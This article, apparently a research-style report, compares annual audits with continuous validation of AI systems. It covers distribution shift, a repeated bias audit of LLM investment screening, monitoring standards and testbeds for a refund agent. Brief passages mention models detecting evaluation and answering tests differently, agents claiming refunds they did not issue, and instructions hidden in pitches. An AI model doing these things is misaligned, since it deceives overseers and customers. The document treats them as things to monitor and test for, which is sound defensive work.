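# Continuous validation of AI systems under distribution shift, compared with annual evaluation

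## Annual suites, continuous validation and distribution shift

Organisations test an AI system and then rely on it for months or years. During that time, its users or their questions may change, and the supplier may alter or replace the underlying model. A test result from before such a change can be wrong afterwards while still looking valid. Organisations can deal with this in two broad ways. Under annual evaluation, an organisation runs a fixed set of tests, or commissions an audit, about once a year and relies on the result until the next one. Under continuous validation, it tests the system repeatedly while it is in use, on a short schedule or after each relevant change, against limits set beforehand.

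Existing law includes both annual evaluation and continuous validation. Under Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an AI hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems and monitoring once they are on the market.

### One system over one year

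In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) built a fairly ordinary AI system in which a language model reads a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decides whether a venture fund should invest and how much. To audit it for bias, Facchini held the pitch fixed and varied only the founder's name and university. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A second followed in September 2026 and a third five weeks later, for a total of 248,400 model calls. Founders from elite universities got more money in every run.

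Suppose a fund had started using this tool in September 2025 and commissioned the audit that same month. Under the annual regime, the fund would file the audit report and change nothing for a year. Of the four models in the first round, two were retired within the year and a third became unavailable through the access route that the audit had used. The fourth kept its name, but its premium for elite graduates shrank to about four fifths of the original size. A fund using one of the retired models would have had to switch to a successor that its audit report did not cover. A fund using the fourth model would have learned of the change only at the next audit, and could not have told whether it had happened the previous October or in August.

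Under continuous validation, the fund keeps the invented founder profiles and sends some of them to the model every week or month. It compares the answers with its September 2025 baseline. It also sets a limit, say a change of a tenth in the premium for elite graduates, beyond which someone must investigate. If the provider announces a replacement model, the fund runs a full new round at once. This requires extra model calls and staff time, including time spent on false alarms. In return, the fund learns roughly when each detected change happened and bases fewer decisions on an outdated figure. Facchini's data cannot show whether monthly tests would have caught this decline early, because there were no measurements between the two Septembers.

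The fund's applicants may also change. If most pitches in spring come from biotechnology instead of software, the stored profiles will not reflect the shift, because they are fixed by design. For this system, the evidence on that point is fairly reassuring. Facchini varied only the industry in the pitch and found that the bias did not depend on it. After a correction for the number of tests, the premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and all three exceptions came from one model.

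### Benchmarks, audits and monitoring

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on equal terms. An evaluation suite combines several benchmarks and other tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that operate them, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An audit is broader than a benchmark or suite because an auditor might run a benchmark and also ask staff why they released the model despite the result.

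*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, gives the broadest definition of monitoring: any type of measurement of a system that has gone into at least partial operation. This includes both server error counts and weekly safety tests. Continuous validation is narrower because it requires a test with a pass/fail threshold, so a dashboard without a threshold is only monitoring.

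| | What it involves | Who usually runs it | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule | Developers, academic researchers | Inputs and outputs |
| Evaluation suite | Several benchmarks and other tests together | Developers, outside evaluators | Inputs and outputs, sometimes a version of the model without safeguards |
| Audit | Tests, plus records, claims and interviews | Independent auditors, regulators | Anything from an ordinary endpoint to model weights, internal documents and staff |
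| Monitoring | Any measurement of a system in use | The developer, or the organisation that deploys the system | Logs and live traffic |
| Continuous validation | Repeated tests of a system in use, against stated limits | The developer, the deploying organisation or an outside tester | A lasting connection to the endpoint and a stored baseline; for some questions also live inputs and fresh correct answers |

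The endpoint in this table is the address a customer uses to call a model hosted by a provider. A tester who has only the endpoint has what auditors call black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but must guess at the rest. White-box access adds the model's internals and training process, and grey-box access lies somewhere between. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches these levels to the people who typically have them. A developer's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators may have either. Outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access.

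The fund in the example does not fit neatly into this scheme because it sees all of its own traffic, which no outside researcher does, but can access the model only through the endpoint. Facchini points out that proposals for continuous auditing tend to assume that whoever monitors a system can also change it. A fund that rents its model from a provider can do little more than change the prompt or switch provider.

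Deeper access also lets auditors reach conclusions with more confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, not of those companies' customers. At the lowest level, an auditor spends perhaps a few weeks with a system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. Such an audit can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, but it will miss a gap between what the company has written down and what it does. At the third level, the auditor continues monitoring for several years, and a certificate lapses automatically when something material changes. That kind of audit already includes continuous validation, so annual evaluation and continuous validation differ most at the lowest levels of assurance.

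### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or circumstances in a system's test and those in its current use. If x is an input and y is the correct answer or true outcome, then P(x) is the probability of each input, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer or outcome given that input. Their product is the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x). A shift has occurred when the joint distribution in use differs from the one in the test. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

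In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(y|x), does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct label stays the same. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of photographs and 30% of cartoons. If the test set is 95% photographs and 5% cartoons, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If users then send 40% cartoons, it rises to 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 30% = 13.2%. Calculating the new rate requires no new test, only the old error rates and a count of what users now send. An organisation can recalculate an old result this way only if the test covered all the relevant kinds of input and reported them separately.

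In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. Medical diagnosis is the standard example, because the disease causes the symptoms, as *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) notes. Suppose a system correctly flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. When 1% of patients are ill, 10,000 patients yield 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so a flag is right about 15% of the time. If 10% are ill during an outbreak, the same number of patients yields 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so a flag is right two-thirds of the time. Flags have become more reliable although neither the system nor the symptoms of the disease have changed, but the system now misses 100 ill patients instead of 10.

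In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. In credit scoring, the usual cause is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. For example, applicants with a certain income and debt might default 4% of the time before a recession and 9% after it. Similarly, the correct answer to a chatbot user's question about a tax rule can change when parliament amends the rule. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept drift the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, since the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as correct.

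Concept drift causes the same problem for annual evaluation and continuous validation, because a fixed suite's answer key goes out of date. If a tax rule changes in June, a model that still gives January's answer will pass a weekly test for the rest of the year. Running the suite more often does not fix this. The suite needs updated correct answers, which tend to be late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use.

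A change in P(y|x) does not by itself identify concept drift, because label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, as in the example, where the same flag means something different in an outbreak. A stricter definition of concept drift also requires P(x) to stay the same, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) groups shifts that fit none of the types as "other shift". In practice, several factors often change together. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution over time. Here the term has the narrow sense of a change in which answer is correct for a given input.

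### Change in the world and change in the system

These shifts all happen outside the system, but the system itself can also change. The model may have new weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Someone may have edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. The tools that the model can call, such as a search engine or a database, may return different results, and the provider may have changed the serving software, the safety filters or the default settings. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it serves a model under the same name, from product drift, in which the model behind the name is replaced or disappears.

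A single formula shows how the two sources mix. Let Q(r|x) be the probability that the system gives response r to input x, and let w(x, r) be 1 if that response is wrong or harmful and 0 if it is acceptable. The failure rate in use is then

R = Σ P(x) · Q(r|x) · w(x, r), summed over all inputs x and responses r.

Users determine P, the world and its rules determine w, and the system determines only Q. A change in any of the three can trigger an alarm on R.

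Suppose a customer-service model fails on 1% of easy questions and 11% of hard ones, and 10% of questions are hard. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. One month, the monitor shows a rate of 4%. The share of hard questions may have risen to 30%, which gives 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%. Or the provider may have changed something that makes the model fail twice as often on both kinds, which gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but the company might respond to the first by sending hard questions to a human and to the second by raising the problem with its provider.

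To tell the two apart, the company can send the model a stored set of questions with the original mix and mark the answers by the original key. This keeps P and w fixed, so any lasting difference must come from Q. In the first case the stored set still gives 2%, and in the second it gives 4%. A sample of live traffic reflects changes in users and in the world, which the stored set misses, but it doesn't show what caused a difference. A company that relies on live traffic alone will therefore often misidentify the cause.

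The separation is less clean in practice than in the formula. Users adapt to a system, so a change in Q can change P some weeks later. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note, so they may answer a stored test differently from a real customer's request. Chance can also affect the results, because most language models give varying answers to the same input and samples are often small. In a sample of 100, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% is only two extra failures, which is weak evidence of a real change.

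For these reasons, an alarm is best treated as a reason to reassess the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that because detectors raise false alarms and miss subtle changes, an alarm should trigger a reassessment, and the absence of an alarm does not prove that earlier guarantees still hold. The responses it lists range from additional human review to collecting a new test set that represents current use.

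### The state of practice

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the fullest survey of what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that produced it, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 members of a larger consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. Staff also reviewed 87 papers that had appeared by June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

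This method yields a catalogue of concerns. It does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems, how often they do so or what they find, and its literature stops more than a year short of the present. Within those limits it is useful, above all for its six categories of monitoring. Applied to the venture fund, they look like this:

- Functionality: does the tool still judge pitches as the fund intended?
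- Operations: does the endpoint respond, and at a steady speed?
- Human factors: do the fund's partners understand the recommendations, or do they simply wave them through?
- Security: can a founder hide an instruction to the model in the text of a pitch?
- Compliance: does the tool still meet the law on discrimination?
- Large-scale impacts: if many funds rent the same model, do the same founders get turned down everywhere?

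An annual bias audit addresses the fifth question and perhaps part of the sixth. Weekly runs of the stored profiles address the same questions more often, so a higher frequency does not by itself widen a regime's coverage. Vadlamani and colleagues also use the categories for audits.

In the functionality category, which is closest to continuous validation, participants had more trouble with how to measure than with what to measure. They lacked established baselines and thresholds for triggering a review, as well as reliable sets of correct answers, and they had trouble detecting drift at all. The workshops produced no recommendation on how often to test. Participants asked whether new tests should run on a schedule or in response to events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The open questions highlighted in NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the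 publication, include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

That does not go as far as endorsing continuous validation. It does not favour annual evaluation either, whose tools are hardly more mature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

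### The argument for continuous validation

Those who favour continuous validation mostly argue from how quickly AI systems change. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". But speed alone does not establish that anyone should test more often. The full argument has four premises:

1. Systems in use change within the year.
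2. The changes matter for risk, in that they would alter a decision about the system.
3. Repeated tests can detect these changes, and without so many false alarms that people stop responding.
4. The gain from finding out earlier is worth the cost.

The argument fails if any one of them is false, and each may hold for one system and fail for another.

Facchini's venture-screening audit strongly supports the first premise for models that a provider serves, since none of the four models remained both available and unchanged throughout the year. This finding doesn't extend to organisations that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Those organisations decide when the weights change, although their users may still shift.

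The same study's evidence on the second premise is more mixed, because how much a change matters depends on the decision the result is used for. The bias kept its direction throughout, so a regulator who wanted to know in September 2026 whether these models favour elite graduates would have got the right answer from the year-old report. But a regulator who relied on the size of the effect, for example to judge whether it stayed below a legal limit, could have been misled.

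As for the third premise, small changes take many trials to detect, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. The surviving model's elite premium fell by about a fifth. To detect that fall as reliably as the premium itself, a new run needs about 25 times as many calls, even if the baseline is known exactly, and about 50 times as many if the baseline comes from a run of equal size. A small weekly check would detect if the premium vanished or the model stopped answering, but it would probably have missed this fall unless the fund pooled many weeks of results.

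The fourth premise depends on what the organisation can do with an early warning. A warning is most useful where harm accumulates daily and someone has the power to stop or replace the system, and of little use where the organisation would carry on regardless. The premise also need not hold for everything an audit covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they occur, and leave the behaviour of the endpoint to continuous automated checks. Under this arrangement the annual audit stays, and the fourth premise has to hold only for the automated checks and the reviews of releases and incidents.

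## How long an audit result stays true

An audit report describes how a system behaved on a particular date, but its readers usually want to know how the system behaves now. Facchini uses "temporal validity" to mean how long an audit result accurately describes the responses returned for the audited identifier, which is the model name a customer puts in each request. Temporal validity applies to each result rather than to the model, so two results from the same audit, such as the direction of a bias and its size, can stop being true at different times.

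An audit's legal period of validity can differ from how long its result stays true, because legislators set the period in advance and the system may change before it ends. Whether systems change within the year therefore matters most where a rule treats an audit as current for twelve months.

### What the annual rules require

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. Besides the yearly bias audit, the law requires employers to publish information about the audit and give certain notices to candidates or employees, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The one-year condition depends only on the audit's date. If a provider replaces the underlying model two months after the audit, the employer's audit is still less than a year old.

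The main official review of the law is an audit of its enforcement by the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli. It covered DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit appeared in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", partly because DCWP's own compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports second-hand that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that DCWP had missed, while DCWP had found one. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted on the blog 100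 Percent Bronx (2025). DCWP has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

These findings concern missing audits and don't show how many of the published figures still described the tools in use. But a department that struggles to notice a missing audit is unlikely to notice that a published one is out of date.

Illinois has also introduced a yearly audit, but of companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. An independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's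 safety and transparency requirements, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test how a model behaves. Because the audited company trains the model itself, a supplier cannot make the audit outdated by swapping the model.

In Illinois, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The developer explains in its own published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A new safety filter or default setting might therefore change a model's answers without leading to a new report.

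Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that New York State's RAISE Act is similar to the Illinois law but does not require annual independent audits. The act requires large developers to review their safety framework at least once a year and to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law. Of the three laws, only Local Law 144 requires a system's outputs to have been measured within the past year for the system to be used.

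### Version drift and product drift

An audit result for a hosted model can expire when the provider changes how it serves the model (version drift) or replaces or removes the model (product drift). Providers have documented both. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter but the same weights, which is version drift. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, which is product drift.

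Providers usually give a date for product drift but are less exact about version drift. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but it does not say when. An auditor who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the provider has changed how it serves the model or secretly replaced the model. Facchini therefore claims only that the outputs returned under the model's identifier have changed.

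Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early measurement of such changes by querying two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in March 2023 and again in June. Facchini recounts that they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated the models. So a served model's behaviour could change considerably within three months. But some behaviour is more stable. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managerial decisions and found its responses largely consistent.

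Neither study examined how such changes affect an audit result that someone already relies on. To find out, an auditor has to repeat the audit after a realistic interval.

### The repeated venture-screening audit

The original pitch in Facchini's audit was for an AI language-learning tool. The audit combined 36 founder names with six universities to make 216 profiles. The names were three women's and three men's from each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each profile was run 25 times, so one full run took 5,400 calls.

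The second round, in September 2026, covered six models instead of the original four. The third, in October, also covered six models but used six pitches, including the original, and accounts for 194,400 of the 248,400 calls. The first two rounds used byte-for-byte identical prompts, so wording cannot explain a difference between their results.

The table shows when each of the four original models became or will become unavailable, and how the notice compares with the minimum in the provider's documentation.

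| Model in the first round | What happened to it | Minimum notice in the documentation | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available in October 2026; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| gemini-2.0-flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
| mistral-large-2411 (Mistral) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
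| DeepSeek-V3.1 (hosted by Together AI) | Together AI withdrew it from the access route on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not documented |

Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and Together AI to find out what providers promise. The minimum notice for generally available models ranges from none to six months. In the two cases that allow a comparison, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the six months in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

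These notice periods also have little legal force. None of the contracts guarantees a particular model will stay stable, and all reserve the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. Anthropic, for instance, promises 60 days' notice before a deprecation in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms. One person coded the passages, with help from a language model. Large customers may have better terms in private contracts.

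Four of the six firms provide pinned model names, which denote a fixed version and offer some protection. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned name will stay the same, and that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Pinned names therefore protect customers better against silent replacement than against version drift.

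### The model that kept its name

The surviving model, gpt-4.1, had a pinned, dated name. It invested in every founder in both years, so any bias showed up in the amounts. In September 2025, founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average than the others, and a year later €12,966 more.

Facchini mainly reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Other effects changed more. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with White American names in 2025 and none in 2026. The penalty for a Chinese rather than an American university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British one by 79%.

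A joint test of all nine effects in the audit found evidence that the overall pattern differed between the two years (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). The evidence for any single effect is weaker and depends on whether each call or each founder name is treated as an independent observation. When each call is, the fall in the elite premium remains significant after correction for testing nine effects (p = 0.029). When each of the 36 founder names is, none of the nine changes is significant after correction, and the p-value for the fall in the elite premium is 0.084 before correction and 0.585 after it.

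Counting by name rather than by call is appropriate for generalising to other founders, because 5,400 calls using only 36 names provide little evidence about other names. It also makes small changes hard to detect. With this method, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.18 in the elite premium, before any correction, so it would probably have missed a real fall of 0.10. A separate test rules out a change as large as 0.20 in the elite premium, but not in the advantage for French names. The 2025 figure for the elite premium was therefore still a fair approximation in 2026. The 2025 figure for French names had become misleading or had been partly due to chance.

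In an exploratory breakdown, almost all of the fall in the elite premium came from the comparison between Harvard and Utah. Harvard graduates received €29,269 more than Utah graduates in 2025 and €17,629 more in 2026. The gaps between the British universities and between the Chinese universities hardly changed. An auditor who had tested only Oxford and Sussex would have concluded that the old result was still accurate.

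The records of the first round, in September 2025, are also incomplete, because the software began logging the model name that the provider reported for each response only in September 2026. Billing records support the identity of three of the four original models. No such record survives for gpt-4.1, so the only evidence of which model answered is the code that made the requests. Facchini developed the theory and the hypothesis of version drift after the first two rounds, which supplied all the data for the one-year comparison. The comparison therefore shows that the data fit the theory, but it doesn't test a prediction made in advance.

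### Successor models

Most organisations will face product drift, because they must switch models when the old one becomes unavailable. Facchini compared each original model with the one its provider offered in September 2026. In the table, the gap is the average funding for elite founders minus the average for the others, counting unfunded founders as zero.

| Provider | Original: premium (d) and gap | Successor: premium (d) and gap |
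|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1: 0.37, €12,966 | gpt-5.6-sol: 0.34, €24,987 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash: 0.42, €32,141 | gemini-3.7-flash: 0.41, €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1: 0.24, €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 0.77, €75,055 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411: 0.23, €24,084 | mistral-large-2512: 0.51, €19,691 |

In all four pairs, the nine effects as a group differed significantly between the original model and its successor. DeepSeek's was the only change in the elite premium that stayed significant after correction for all 36 comparisons (p = 0.036). Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day. The other three originals ran a year before their successors, so those comparisons cannot separate the change of model from anything else that changed in that time.

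The two measures in the table often disagree. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but fell in euros, because the successor's amounts varied much less overall. OpenAI's premium barely changed in standard deviations but nearly doubled in euros. So whether an old result still describes a successor depends partly on which measure the auditor reported. A report that gives the average amounts, their spread and the share of founders who received funding is easier to compare with a later one.

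In DeepSeek's models, the bias also shifted from how much money founders received to whether they received any. The original model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor about 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds, although elite founders' overall advantage had more than doubled.

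### Drift or instability

Two runs a year apart can give different results even if the model has not drifted, because answers vary by chance and conditions on a provider's servers can differ from one hour to the next. The joint test for gpt-4.1 accounts for chance variation between founder names, but not between whole runs of the same model. To estimate the variation between runs, an auditor needs repeated runs over a period in which nothing important has changed.

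The October round, five weeks after the second, is one such repetition. For gpt-4.1, the elite premium was 0.38, compared with 0.37 in September, and none of the nine effects changed significantly. The elite premium and the effects of French names, Han Chinese names and British universities changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The effects for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names changed at most twice as much, so ordinary variation could explain their change over the year. These ratios are rough because each relies on a single repetition.

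Two newer models were less steady. The premium of gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks. Judging by the two runs' margins of error, call-by-call chance alone would rarely produce a difference above about 0.07. But during the one-day September run, the premium had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The five-week fall is about as large as that rise, and Facchini interprets it as instability rather than drift.

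The premium of Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remains significant when names are treated as the observations. The model also chose exactly €420,000 in 28.2% of October's responses, up from 4.7% in September. During the October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, so Anthropic may have served the model under two different sets of conditions. Because the audit was repeated only once, Facchini cannot say whether the change was lasting or noise. The other two models that kept their names, from DeepSeek and Mistral, showed no change that was significant after correction.

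The elite premium of gpt-4.1 fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year, and the main evidence that this was drift is the October repetition. It suggests that gpt-4.1 varies less from run to run than gpt-5.6-sol, whose variation was large enough to explain a fall of this size.

For a model as unstable as gpt-5.6-sol, a single run may give a figure far from the model's average on the day of the audit. Repeating the audit every month would give a different figure each time, and staff could spend much of the year investigating changes that never happened. Automated change detectors have the same problem. It would help more to make several runs close together at the first audit, randomise their order and report the spread between them, so that later auditors could compare new results with it.

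### What lasts longer than a single model

The direction of the bias persisted, however, which is a good argument for annual audits. All sixteen runs of the original pitch, on ten models from five providers, showed an elite premium, and in fourteen of them it was positive for at least 34 of the 36 names. The premium for female founders was also positive in every run. Advice based on the first round, such as removing the university from the prompts, would still have applied after every change of model since.

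Facchini builds on this result with a theory called evidence anchoring, which holds that how long an audit result stays true depends on who controls changes to the model and on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models. Models that learn from similar data may all pick up the same preference for elite founders, and a successor will probably have it too. An auditor can therefore test several successive models and report a finding about the class that stays true after any one of them is replaced. The study covers only the case in which a provider controls the model and the whole class shares the bias, so the theory's other three combinations remain untested.

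Its support for class-level audits is also narrower than sixteen out of sixteen suggests. The elite premium was chosen as the test case because it was large and present in every model, which also made it more likely than most effects to persist. Many discrimination audits concern a founder's or applicant's origin, and the results for origin were less stable. The French advantage in gpt-4.1 is the clearest example. Each group had only three names per gender, and removing one name reversed an origin effect in 13 of the 16 runs, although only where the effect was already small. A finding about a class needs a large effect or many more names to be reliable for a year.

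A class of models can also change as new models join it. In October, only three combinations of model and pitch lacked a clear elite premium, and all three involved gpt-5.6-sol. Its average premium over the six pitches was 0.17, and it showed none for the climate technology pitch. If later models resemble it, even the direction of the bias will eventually need another test. Facchini's results from two Septembers show that the direction lasted a year for these models, but they don't support assuming it will last longer.

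## Risk testbeds and how they are built

Facchini could repeat the venture-screening audit because the prompts were still on file and each test was a single question with a single answer. A customer-service agent is harder to retest because it looks up orders and pays out money over a conversation of many turns. A repeat test needs the same customers, order database and payment tool, which an organisation has to build and maintain if it wants to test every month.

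### What "testbed" means

"Risk testbed" has no settled definition, and institutions differ even on what "testbed" means. A U.S. Senate (2025) bill defines it as a "facility or mechanism" for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing of a technology's functionality, performance and security. In IFP's *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, it is typically a facility where expert staff evaluate one type of technology. NITRD, a US federal research programme, lists 40 federally funded testbeds, some physical and some virtual, in its *AI R&D Testbed Inventory* and describes them mainly as research aids. Estonia's testbed for high-risk AI combines technical tests with legal advice, according to BABL AI's *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development*. Researchers use the word more loosely. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) use it for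 an existing benchmark in which they ran an experiment.

Here, a risk testbed is an environment that an organisation keeps between tests and uses to run a system repeatedly on tasks chosen to bring out specified harms. The tester decides how the users, tools and data in it behave. The environment can consist entirely of software.

In a testbed, unlike in a question-and-answer benchmark, the system can also act, and the tester can check what it did. An agent might tell a customer that no refund is possible and then issue one anyway, which the tester would find only by checking the database.

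In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tries out a system with a regulator's guidance. Estonia's testbed resembles one in that it includes cooperation with supervisory authorities. Programmers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment, which any testbed needs if the system it tests can take actions.

Live monitoring may detect a failure only after it has harmed a customer. In a testbed, nobody loses money, and testers can stage situations that occur only once a year in real traffic.

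### Building a testbed for a refund agent

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, sets out steps for testing a complete AI system and not only the model inside it. Suppose an online shop follows these steps to test an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds.

The shop first lists possible harms by asking what the agent can do, which safeguards are in place and what would happen if they failed. The guide's examples for customer service include inventing a refund policy, processing the wrong refund and claiming to have done something it didn't do. For each harm, the shop writes tasks and decides what counts as a failure. The table gives four examples with illustrative limits.

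| Harm | Task | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids | A customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, when the policy allows 30, and keeps insisting | The database shows a refund | 1 percentage point above the baseline |
| The agent withholds a refund that is due | The same customer asks after 20 days | The database shows no refund | 1 percentage point above the baseline |
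| The agent claims an action it did not take | The payment tool returns an error | The agent says that the money is on its way | 1 percentage point above the baseline |
| The agent reveals another customer's data | A customer asks about a stranger's order number | The reply contains the stranger's address | No failures |

The shop needs both tasks because, with only the first, an agent that refused every refund would pass. It also needs many versions of each, with different products, amounts and writing styles. Singapore AISI recommends mapping the categories and variations beforehand, choosing cases from each, and starting with a small sample to find mistakes in the test itself.

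The shop next needs an environment, and it can copy the design of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Neither the agent nor the customer sees the benchmark's database of orders directly. The agent reads and changes it only through tools and has to follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. It is given a private instruction, such as to return an item, and sees the conversation but not the tool calls. The shop would fill the database with invented orders and replace its payment service with a stand-in that records refunds without paying them. It would leave its usual filters on and connect to the agent the same way customers do.

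*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed at the digital bank Nubank for an agent that handles payment card problems in Brazil. A simulator intercepts the agent's tool calls and makes up plausible results. These have to stay consistent within a conversation, so a card's status should not change between two look-ups unless someone has changed it. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the agent to the simulator, and the team had to keep tool descriptions, login arrangements and simulator profiles in line with the real system. Without this upkeep, a testbed gradually stops resembling the real system, and its results lose their value even if it runs every week.

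### Graders, baselines and limits

A grader decides whether each conversation was a failure. For refunds, a fixed rule is often enough. *τ-bench* compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and also checks that the agent gave the customer the information the task required. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same conversation, but it can fail an agent that solved the problem in a different acceptable way.

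An invented refund policy is harder to catch with a rule, so the shop would use human reviewers or a language model as a judge. If it uses a model, it should check the model's verdicts against human ones on a sample of conversations. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking model judges, draws partly on *τ-bench*'s 115 retail tasks.

Even a fairly accurate judge can hide a change in the failure rate. Suppose the agent invents a policy in 2% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the good conversations. The measured failure rate is then 2% × 90% + 98% × 3% = 4.7%, and most of the flags are wrong. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the measured rate rises only to 6.5%, an increase of a little over a third.

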